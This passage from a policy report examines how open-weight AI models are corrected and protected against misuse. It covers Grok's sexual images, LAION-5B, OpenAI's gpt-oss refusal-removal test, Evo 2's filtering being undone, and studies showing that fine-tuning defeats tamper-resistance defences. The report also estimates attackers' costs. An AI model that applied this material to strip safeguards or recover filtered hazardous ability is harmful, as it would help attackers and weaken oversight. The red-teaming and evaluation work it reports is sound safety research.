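Once governments and victims protested, however, xAI could change the system for everyone. On 8 January 2026 it restricted image generation on X to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January it blocked requests to show real people in revealing clothing. But Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and its separate app and website kept producing sexual images in private.

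Removing the images already posted was harder than correcting the model. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still on X on 15 January. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct URL could still view it.

### Attempts to reverse an open release

| What needed correcting | When it appeared | Correction | Time taken | What remained |
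|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's image editing on X | December 2025 | Restrictions on 8 and 14 January 2026 | 10 to 16 days | Posted images; Grok's app and website |
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | August 2022 | Filtered successor in November 2022 | 3 months | Existing copies of 1.x |
| LAION-5B | March 2022 | Offline in December 2023; cleaned version in August 2024 | 21 to 29 months | Models trained on the original |
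| Models of real people on Civitai | November 2022 | Ban in May 2025 | 30 months | Over 5,000 copies on Hugging Face |

Some of the delays in the table depended on when people noticed a problem or chose to act, so they do not reflect only how correctable each system was. Stability AI released a filtered model within three months, which is fairly quick. The corrections differed more in how many users they reached. xAI's limits applied immediately to everyone who used Grok on X, whereas Stability AI's applied only to people who chose the new model.

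The image dataset LAION-5B shows how correcting a dataset can leave models already trained on it in use. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* that the dataset contained known abuse imagery. The researchers had compared digital fingerprints of its images with lists of known material, so they did not have to look at the pictures. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*, they found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION, the organisation behind the dataset, took it offline immediately and republished it the following August with thousands of links removed. Models trained on the earlier version, including Stable Diffusion, are still in common use.

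Even if LAION had removed the abuse images from its dataset before anyone trained on it, models might still have been able to produce abuse imagery. According to Fortune (2023), researchers had long thought that image models did this by combining what they learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. A few thousand abuse images among billions of others may have made this easier, but removing them would have left the pornography and the ordinary photographs in place.

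Payment companies did more to restrict Civitai than its own rules had. In May 2025 the site lost its card processor and banned models of real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from payment companies and new laws for the ban. Users had begun organising before it took effect. They saved the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The models also broke Hugging Face's rules, but Kamachee and colleagues report that some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

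Even so, 5,000 is only about a seventh of the number of celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The two figures cover different dates and may use different definitions, and private copies certainly exist. But the ban probably made most of these models harder for a casual user to find.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles matter even when determined people can get round them. They cite research finding that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill. During a wave of such images in South Korea in 2024, more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. A missing download page might well stop a schoolboy who wants to humiliate a classmate, but it will hardly affect members of a dark-web forum who already share the files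 among themselves.

Laws came later still, and most of the early ones dealt with images. The US Take It Down Act targets the people who distribute them. Arkansas went further in April 2025 and allowed its attorney general to sue developers whose image generators lack reasonable safeguards. In Britain, abuse images were already illegal whether or not AI had made them, and the government has since banned models built to make them. Developing a model to produce highly realistic abuse imagery can bring up to five years in prison, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). The European Union still had no uniform ban in March 2026, when a new directive was under negotiation. In October, the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* again called for such a ban.

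In February 2025, police from 19 countries identified 273 suspects and arrested 25 in an operation against a group that distributed AI-generated abuse imagery. Europol, which coordinated the operation, said the lack of national laws had made the investigation exceptionally difficult. A ban on models that generate such imagery lets police charge someone whose computer they have already seized, but it does not help them find a copy kept on an offline computer.

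Stable Diffusion 1.x, released in 2022, made still images, so developers of video generators could still choose what to publish. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten popular open-weight video models and found that none of the developers reported testing what their model could do after harmful fine-tuning. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Wan 2.x models, said it had filtered its training data for sexual content but gave no details. Among the models the researchers could compare on Civitai, Wan 2.x accounted for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the other videos, so its popularity explains most of its share of the sexual ones. Still, Alibaba published the weights after seeing what had happened with image generators.

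## gpt-oss: a developer tries to make its own model dangerous

In the summer of 2025, before OpenAI published the weights of its language model gpt-oss-120b, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. The developers of those video models had not reported a test of this kind. Wallace and colleagues removed the model's refusals, trained it further in biology and in hacking, and compared the results with other models. They concluded that releasing it would add little to what people could already do, and OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

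Earlier open releases, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, came with figures on how often the model refused unsafe requests. OpenAI wanted to know what its model could do after someone removed its refusals.

### How the researchers set up the test

The researchers used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for some outputs so that it produces more of them. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, while its performance on general science questions stayed about the same. They then trained one version on biology, with expert material and a web browser, and another on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles. OpenAI did not release either version.

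They compared these versions with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a hosted model.

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model's dangerous ability in biology is High if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level, so a model weaker than o3 should be below it too. The margin was not large, because by July 2025 OpenAI was already treating the newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology.

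### What the biology training achieved

Four of the tests covered different parts of a biologist's work. One had multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how usually learned in a laboratory. Another required long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. In ProtocolQA, models had to correct mistakes in published laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench set the same task with procedures that were not online, which scientists had written from their own work. The table gives percentage scores from Wallace and colleagues' charts, with OpenAI's estimates for human experts.

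| Test | gpt-oss as released | gpt-oss after biology training | Best other open model | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 (Kimi K2) | 76.9 | 80 |
| Long answers on biological threats | 0.0 | 71.5 | 76.8 (Qwen3 Thinking) | 72.0 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 28.2 | 23.8 (DeepSeek R1) | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 25.7 | 18.4 (DeepSeek R1) | 32.2 | 36.4 |

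The largest change came from making the model willing to answer rather than more skilled. The released model scored zero on the long-answer questions because it refused them. Training it only to stop refusing raised the score to 62.5%, and everything else the researchers did added only nine points. On the other three tests, which mostly look like ordinary laboratory questions, removing refusals changed the score by no more than four points in either direction.

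Most of the remaining gain on tacit knowledge came from the web browser. The extra biology material, some of which a novice could not have assembled, raised that score by 0.3 points. It helped more on ProtocolQA, but the model still scored barely half as high as the experts.

The trained model and o3 scored almost the same on tacit knowledge. In the study's text, gpt-oss is one point ahead, but Zhang reports it as 1.2 points behind, which matches the scores in the table. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the trained model did about as well as o3 in these tests, and three to five points better than a version of DeepSeek R1 with web access. "Below o3" therefore fairly describes the model's performance on laboratory procedures but understates its factual knowledge.

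OpenAI's case that o3 was below High, and that gpt-oss was therefore below it too, depended heavily on the models' weakness at finding out why a laboratory procedure had failed. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and reviewed the study's methods, points out that o3 had already beaten the expert benchmark in three of four biology evaluations, falling short only on ProtocolQA. OpenAI then added TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also fell short.

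It is reasonable to treat the model's weakness at troubleshooting as evidence of safety, since a novice who can't fix a failed experiment is unlikely to produce a weapon. But if a later tool made the model better at this one task, much of the evidence for its safety would no longer apply.

### What the hacking training achieved

The training barely improved the model's hacking. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the trained version scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles kept out of the training. Its gain over the original gpt-oss was small enough to be due to chance. No model could complete, without help, any of five tests on simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to carry out a series of steps to reach a goal.

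Removing refusals and browsing the web, the two methods that had helped most in biology, helped little with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks. The trained model did not use its web browser 74% of the time, and browsing found something useful in only 4% of cases.

Most of the model's failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools, and giving up on promising approaches too early, which had little to do with hacking itself. Wallace and colleagues estimated that if an attacker let the model retry each professional puzzle, it would take about 367 attempts to solve 75% of them. That may be practical for someone privately searching publicly available code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live network would probably attract attention.

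### Marginal risk and the decision to release

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune it to reach High capability in biology or hacking. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that an attacker could not. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It concluded that the release would not, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without any special training.

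The second question is about marginal risk. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a policy brief, had urged people to judge open models against closed ones or against technology that already existed, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this advice into a framework with six steps:

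1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Using this framework in early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automatically finding software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without consent, which shared fine-tuned models had made much easier to produce. They also checked seven earlier studies of open-model misuse against the framework's six steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

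The gpt-oss study handles some of the steps well. It describes the attacker in detail, compares several models and discusses uncertainty openly. But it barely covers defences, for example whether a supplier would notice a suspicious order for biological materials. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk, although models also differ in how easy they are to run and fine-tune.

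That omission could matter for gpt-oss in particular. The larger version fits on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller one runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory. If two models score the same but one needs far less hardware, publishing that one gives the ability to more people.

The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers gave gpt-oss a browser and special training but tested the three Chinese models without either. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since gpt-oss had the advantage and still gained little over the other models. They are right about marginal risk, but the uneven setup also means that nobody had measured how dangerous the Chinese models, which were the baseline, could become.

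### How small steps can add up

How far gpt-oss was ahead of existing models depended on which models had been released. OpenAI at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1. On tacit knowledge, the trained gpt-oss scored seven points higher than R1, which might have looked like a real advance. While the tests were under way, Moonshot released Kimi K2, and the lead shrank to about one point even though gpt-oss had not changed. But on TroubleshootingBench, neither of the newer models did better than R1, so gpt-oss kept a lead of seven points.

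This sensitivity to timing leads to what might be called the ratchet objection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every developer publishes a model only if its score on a test of dangerous ability is no more than three points above the best open model's. Suppose also that a model that scores 50 or more can give a novice serious help.

| Open release | Score | Points above previous release | Points above first release |
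|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | – | – |
| Second | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| Third | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| Fourth | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| Fifth | 52 | 3 | 12 |
| Sixth | 55 | 3 | 15 |

Each new model raises the baseline for the next, so every release passes, including the fifth, which crosses the danger line. The rule wouldn't even slow the releases much if several developers took turns, since five companies could each release a model within a few months. The baseline also never falls, because nobody can withdraw published weights.

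The *International AI Safety Report* warned of this outcome in its 2025 and 2026 editions. Wallace and colleagues raise the same problem about their own approach and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, the total danger a model poses regardless of what else is available.

The usual reply is that withholding a model achieves little when a similar one is already public, because someone who cannot get the sixth model in the table will use the fifth. Tse and colleagues accept that a release adds little risk if people can already get the same ability cheaply and easily, but they do not think that comparing a model with its rivals on release day is enough to determine what harm may follow later.

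The reply is sound for the sixth model, because a model above the danger line is already available, but it is much weaker for the fifth, which is the first to cross that line. The developer of the fifth model could still correctly say that it is only three points better than the fourth. Each decision looks reasonable given the ones before it, just as each office had good reason to keep buying QWERTY typewriters.

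A fixed ceiling would solve the problem in the example. If no developer published a model that scored 50 or more, the sequence would end at 49, however small the next step was. OpenAI's first question works as such a ceiling, so its decision did not rest on marginal risk alone. But a ceiling stops the ratchet only if all capable developers respect it and someone can tell where it is.

METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model High, such as which expert scores it would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it makes these judgements through a holistic process. It later said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, but they can't tell what score would have led OpenAI to keep the weights private.

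*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that AI companies have no common baseline for marginal risk and that some compare their models with competitors'. Older safety-critical industries usually ask how much risk remains after all precautions and whether that amount is acceptable, so an aircraft maker could not justify a dangerous design by showing that a competitor's was nearly as dangerous.

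Kapoor and colleagues caution that their marginal risk framework is not a complete guide to releasing models, because it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

### What a test before release can bound

When he announced the study, lead researcher Eric Wallace said it aimed to estimate a rough "upper bound" on the possible harm, Infosecurity Magazine reported. But OpenAI cautions that its hacking results are probably lower bounds on what the model can do, because better supporting software or training could raise them substantially.

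Both descriptions make sense if one applies to attackers in August 2025 and the other to later attackers. OpenAI's researchers had better training methods than nearly any attacker in August 2025, so most attackers would have done worse. But the weights will remain available for many years, and future attackers may have methods that OpenAI did not. The test gives a good idea of what a well-funded team could achieve with the techniques of 2025, but it cannot set a limit on what the model could be made to do later.

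Some possible improvements were already visible, because Wallace and colleagues had only simple tools and fairly small training sets, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They cite work in which more elaborate software that splits a job between several copies of a model improved hacking performance. Such software might make the model less likely to give up too soon or lose track of time, and added software has since made other small models more capable. Even if the model did not improve, falling compute prices would make 367 attempts at a puzzle cheaper.

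More computing did not always help, though. When the researchers had the model answer the same multiple-choice biology questions many times and took the most common answer, its scores did not improve. They also found no sign of an easy gain from teaching the model biology that OpenAI had left out. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets in the original training, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that cut. However, the researchers did not try a large amount of further training on biology texts, and they list this as one way they may have underestimated the model.

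The study excluded other possibilities from the start. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate reasons and then publishes its version, which an attacker could download. OpenAI did not ask its reviewers to consider this case, although open weights make this kind of modification possible.

The outside review was useful but narrow. OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Together, METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. One of those led it to replace a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated models' abilities. METR wrote its review under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the text, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

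OpenAI could repeat the test every year with newer methods. A worse result would give defenders some warning but come too late to affect the release.

These tests also become harder to interpret as models improve. Because gpt-oss failed every simulated network and scored half as well as experts on laboratory procedures, it was fairly easy to conclude that it was not yet dangerous. A model that passes might be dangerous or merely good at tests. Zhang reports that in February 2026, after extensive evaluation, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its hosted model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to give clear assurances about the next level of ability.

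### Who else has tested this way

Wallace called the study the first of its kind. If so, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had released the models OpenAI used for comparison without publishing a similar test. OpenAI had tried the method on o4-mini before using it on gpt-oss. Three months after the study came out, none of the video-model developers that Kamachee and colleagues checked had reported a similar test.

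Even when developers test for dangerous abilities, the results can be hard to compare. Zhang found in June 2026 that developers routinely left their assumptions about attackers unstated or inconsistent. In November, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still lacked systematic baselines. Without them, when a developer reports that a new model adds little risk, readers may not be able to tell what the model was compared with.

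Wallace and colleagues did not expect their reassuring result to hold for long. They wrote that even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold if AI kept improving at a similar pace. To keep releasing weights safely, developers would then need other methods, such as training models to resist fine-tuning for certain tasks, and society would need better defences against biological attacks and cyberattacks.

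## Evo 2 and filtered training data: keeping dangerous ability out of a released model

Developers can make a model safer to release by training it to resist fine-tuning. They can also remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and an attacker has less to unlock. Evo 2, an open-weight biological model, was filtered in this way. It learned from genomes, the complete genetic sequences of organisms, and predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. Its developers did not want it to help anyone design a human virus, so they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, other animals, plants and fungi.

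But many of the genomes excluded from Evo 2's training data are public, and so are the model's weights. In 2025 two research teams fine-tuned the model on such genomes and recovered some of the missing ability. The work took James Black, an expert on one of the teams, several weeks.

### A weekend with a coding agent

Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe a much faster attempt in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, published by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Over a weekend in March 2026, Lukosiute, who had worked as an AI engineer but had no experience in biology, fine-tuned Evo 2 on human viruses with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes and runs programs with little supervision. The computing and the agent together cost about $760. Claude Code never refused a request or asked what the work was for.

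The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between at each step. DNA has four letters, so random guessing would score 4 and a perfect model would score 1. For the viruses used in the fine-tuning, the median fell from 3.61 to 2.44. For similar viruses left out of the fine-tuning, it fell only from 3.60 to 3.09, and the group was so small that this could be due to chance. The result for the left-out viruses matters more, because a model can do well on the others by memorising them. Lukosiute stopped the training while the model was still improving, so a longer run might have given a clearer answer.

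Righetti and colleagues think the risk from the modified model is most likely low, because other public models already do better at some of the tasks that matter for misuse. Making a virus also takes a laboratory and skilled work, beyond predicting its genome. But they worry that the same kind of protection might fail as easily on a more capable model.

How much the agent helped is uncertain. Lukosiute had an engineering background, which probably helped, and could use fine-tuning code that another team had published since Black's work. The researchers also had no comparison group working without an agent. Still, they report that Claude did all the hard parts. Nobody can monitor downloaded copies of Evo 2, but the requests went through Anthropic's hosted model, so Anthropic could in principle have noticed them. The researchers recommend that companies extend their misuse filters to this kind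 of work.

Evo 2's developers did at least test the model for biological risks before releasing it. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to run such tests, but fewer than 2.5% of biological model releases come with them, according to an Epoch AI count cited by Righetti and colleagues.

### Deep Ignorance: a language model that never learned the material

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of data filtering in a language model. It compares several otherwise similar models trained from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without hazardous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

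To find the hazardous documents, the researchers first searched for specialist terms. They kept the documents that contained fewer than two of these terms, which were more than 90% of the total. The strictest version of the filter removed all the others. A gentler version used a small AI model to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

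The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions about related but relatively harmless biology, such as how scientists modify viruses. They did not test whether the models could help to make a weapon. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with about 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone. In a harder version, where the models could not compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

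Filtering did not measurably reduce the models' general knowledge, common sense or reading ability. But the strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents, many of them harmless, and standard tests may miss some of the effects.

The researchers then acted as attackers and fine-tuned the models on biology papers. The filtered models learned some of the missing material, but after 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens, they still did much worse than the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid those safeguards but did not restore the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology.

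O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is few in absolute terms. The attack used less than 0.1% as much text as the original training.

Filtering also did little when the prompt contained the missing information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking, additional training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, prevented this, but fine-tuning undid its effect.

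| Attack | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on biology papers | Resists for 10,000 steps | Fails much sooner | Resists about as well as filtering |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary text | Resists | Fails quickly | Not compared here |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Fine-tuning, with the answer in the prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails |

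In 2025 the researchers thought the prompt weakness added little danger, because anyone who could find the right paper to give the model could also read it. The University of Oxford (2025) quoted Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That overstated the results, since the model did some relearning and the researchers tested only one range of attacks.

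O'Brien (2026) has since become more doubtful. In a LessWrong post, he worries that the paper painted "too rosy" a picture and writes that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models. He says he relied too much on the chatbots of 2025 when he assumed that a model with documents in its prompt would add little. By autumn 2026, AI agents were helping him a great deal with programming, which he already knew how to do. A model that can read a hundred papers, combine them and plan the next experiment offers much more than the papers alone.

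The models in the study were also weak. Even the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on the original biology test. A stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from the chemistry and general biology left in its training data. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, along with whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

Filtering can also fail because the developer removes too little. For example, OpenAI halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but this made little difference to the model. Developers rarely publish how much they removed or how they chose it, so outsiders have trouble explaining why one attempt worked and another did not.

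### Defences added after training

Filtering requires a developer to plan ahead, because changing the data means training the model again. Many researchers have therefore looked for defences that a developer can add to a finished model before releasing it. Some are designed to stop later training from making the model harmful, and others to ruin the model's general ability if an attacker tries such training.

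*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these defences on four open-weight models. Earlier studies had usually stopped the attack after a fixed amount of training, but this one continued for 3,375 steps, or three passes through 9,000 harmful requests and answers. Each attack was run at three learning rates, which set how much the weights change at each step, for a total of 72 attacks on defended models.

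In all 72 cases, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. An automated judge scored how useful its answers to harmful requests were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score rose by 0.372, but the smallest rise was 0.022, so the defences were less uniformly weak than a reader might infer from the count of 72.

| Model and defence | Harmfulness at release | Harmfulness at the end | General ability at release | General ability at the end |
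|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with Vaccine | 0.013 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr with CTRAP | 0.028 | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Zephyr with VAA | Below 0.07 | Below 0.07 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

These results are for the highest learning rate. Vaccine failed completely here, since the attacker got a model that was both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP reduced the model's general ability somewhat but left it usable. On Llama 3.1, all six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

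VAA was the exception on Zephyr, where harmfulness stayed below 0.07 throughout. But even before any attack, the defended model scored only 0.425 on general ability, compared with 0.664 for the original. An honest user would have good reason to choose the undefended version, which is still available.

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the failures to the order of events. A developer has to guess what an attack will look like, build a defence around that guess and publish the weights. The attacker sees the result and can then train for longer than the developer expected. The researchers ran each attack only once and used a single set of harmful examples, so the exact scores could change in a repeat. The pattern held, however, across four quite different models.

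*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports stronger resistance from a method called PATCHER, which simulates an attack of several hundred steps, records how the weights moved, and trains the model to stay safe even when its weights shift in that way. It then repeats the process with a new attack. PATCHER uses each simulated attack for many small improvements in the defence, whereas older methods had to simulate a new attack for each improvement, so training against long attacks took too much compute.

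After a 2,000-step attack, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 56% of the requests in one test, while the PATCHER model did so for 18%. PATCHER also cut the rate by more than half in two other tests. TAR, an older defence also designed to resist tampering, did worse than ordinary safety training, with a rate of 91%.

These results do not contradict those of Zloczower and colleagues, who did not test PATCHER and used a different attack. PATCHER's main test used only 200 harmful examples, mixed with 800 mathematics problems. Counting repeats, the model was trained on about 1,600 harmful examples, compared with 27,000 for each model in the other study. However, the attack on PATCHER could change every weight in the model, while the other study's attack trained only a small add-on.

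PATCHER became less effective as the attacker used more examples. It also depended on the attacker's data resembling the developer's. When the harmful examples came from a different collection, the rate in the first test fell only from 76% to 71%. Most of the tests used a model with 1.5 billion weights, about 1/2,000 the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. PATCHER still seems to improve protection against small attacks, including fine-tuning on mostly harmless data.

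An independent test would be more informative. Casper and colleagues found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred training steps.

### What resistance costs an attacker

Enough training can undo any known safeguard, so researchers measure a defence by how much work it adds for the attacker. Manufacturers rate safes in a similar way, by how many minutes they resist a skilled burglar with good tools. A safe that resists for ten minutes is useful if the police arrive in five. But nobody is coming to stop an attacker who has downloaded a model, so they can keep working on it until their money runs out.

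The *Deep Ignorance* attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or 34 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour, that costs $136. At the same speed, the 300 or so steps that might defeat an added safeguard would take half an hour and cost about $4. Filtering therefore raises the attacker's computing bill more than thirtyfold, but many people could still afford it.

Data can cost much more. O'Brien and colleagues used a set of biology papers from a larger project whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They estimate that collecting good material for an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and that dangerous material could be harder to obtain than their harmless substitute.

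The table compares a hobbyist who can spend $2,000 with a group that has $1 million, the minimum budget of the attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study. The data costs of $50,000 and $200,000 are illustrative.

| What the attack requires | Total cost | Hobbyist with $2,000 | Group with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps, free data | $4 | 0.2% of the budget | Less than 0.001% |
| 10,000 steps, free data | $136 | 7% | 0.01% |
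| 100,000 steps, free data | $1,360 | 68% | 0.1% |
| 1 million steps, free data | $13,600 | 7 times the budget | 1.4% |
| 10,000 steps, $50,000 of data | About $50,000 | 25 times | 5% |
| 10,000 steps, $200,000 of data | About $200,000 | 100 times | 20% |

Making the attack ten times longer hardly affects either attacker. The hobbyist can still afford 100,000 steps, which would take a week on two chips. A million steps would stop the hobbyist but not the funded group, which could easily afford to rent 20 chips and finish in a week. No defence in these studies has come close to resisting a million steps.

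Expensive data is a much better obstacle. If the data costs $50,000, the hobbyist can't afford the attack, but the funded group would spend only a twentieth of its budget. For that group, finding a trustworthy expert may be harder than paying one. An attacker without an expert also cannot easily tell whether a model's new answers are right.

These costs are for a small model. Each step costs more on a larger one, so a hobbyist might not be able to fine-tune the biggest models even if those models had no defences.

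If the funded group publishes its dataset, the hobbyist's bill falls from $50,136 to $136. If it publishes the modified model, the hobbyist does not need to train anything. Filtering training data therefore protects a model only while the missing data is hard to get. Evo 2's protection was weak from the start because so many of the missing genomes were public.

Some biological data really is scarce. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 now. The protein data it learned from took decades to gather and cost about $12 billion. Righetti and colleagues support a proposal to let only approved researchers use new datasets on the viruses most likely to cause pandemics. The restriction would not protect data that is already public, and AI agents may get better at assembling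 useful datasets from scattered papers.

### Which harms filtering could delay

Filtering seems least useful against fraud, harassment and propaganda. Writing a dishonest business letter takes the same skill as writing a polite one, and a model doesn't learn that skill from a small set of documents that could be removed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. They cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into producing harmful answers.

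Sexual imagery is a partial exception, but filtering the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 probably prevented little abuse, because people kept using the earlier version.

Hacking is hard to separate from ordinary programming, since people who fix software flaws need to know how to find them. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it was about to publish. According to InternetUA, the company removed cybersecurity material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, while trying to preserve general coding skill.

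In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures. An attacker would lose about one success in ten. The filtered model still did better than Moonshot's previous one, so the release increased what people could do with the company's open models. Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Anyone with enough computing power can now try to train the missing skill back in.

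Filtering makes the most sense for specialist knowledge about biological weapons, and perhaps chemical ones, because a developer can remove the whole field from the training data without much damage to the rest of the model. It could keep a novice from getting expert help from a particular model until somebody publishes the missing data, a modified version of the model, or a comparable model trained without filtering.

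That could happen within months. Evo 2 came out in February 2025, and researchers had partly undone its filtering by the end of the year. Rival models may arrive sooner. By Raschka's estimates, Amazon's Ergo trailed Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro by 84 days. If Moonshot had completely removed an ability and Amazon had not, an equally capable model with that ability might have appeared about three months later. Small teams can also build useful biological models. Three graduate students made Boltz-1, which is as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months.

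If every leading developer filtered the same material, novices might have to wait longer, perhaps a year or more, but nobody has measured this. A funded group with its own experts could probably assemble the data in weeks or months. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models get better at reasoning about what they read. Righetti and colleagues therefore want governments to require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, because screening still applies after someone has modified a model.

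## The price of computing power and what it limits

How much people can afford to do with a downloaded model depends on the rent for a chip and how much the chip can do in an hour. Chip rents rose in 2026, but the cost of a given level of AI ability has been falling several-fold a year.

### Chip rents since 2023

The Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, is one of the most widely used chips for AI. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives its hourly rental price since 2023. The composite index averages prices from many cloud companies, with more weight on the largest. The contract prices show the middle half of the range for customers who commit to a year.

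| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Last quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

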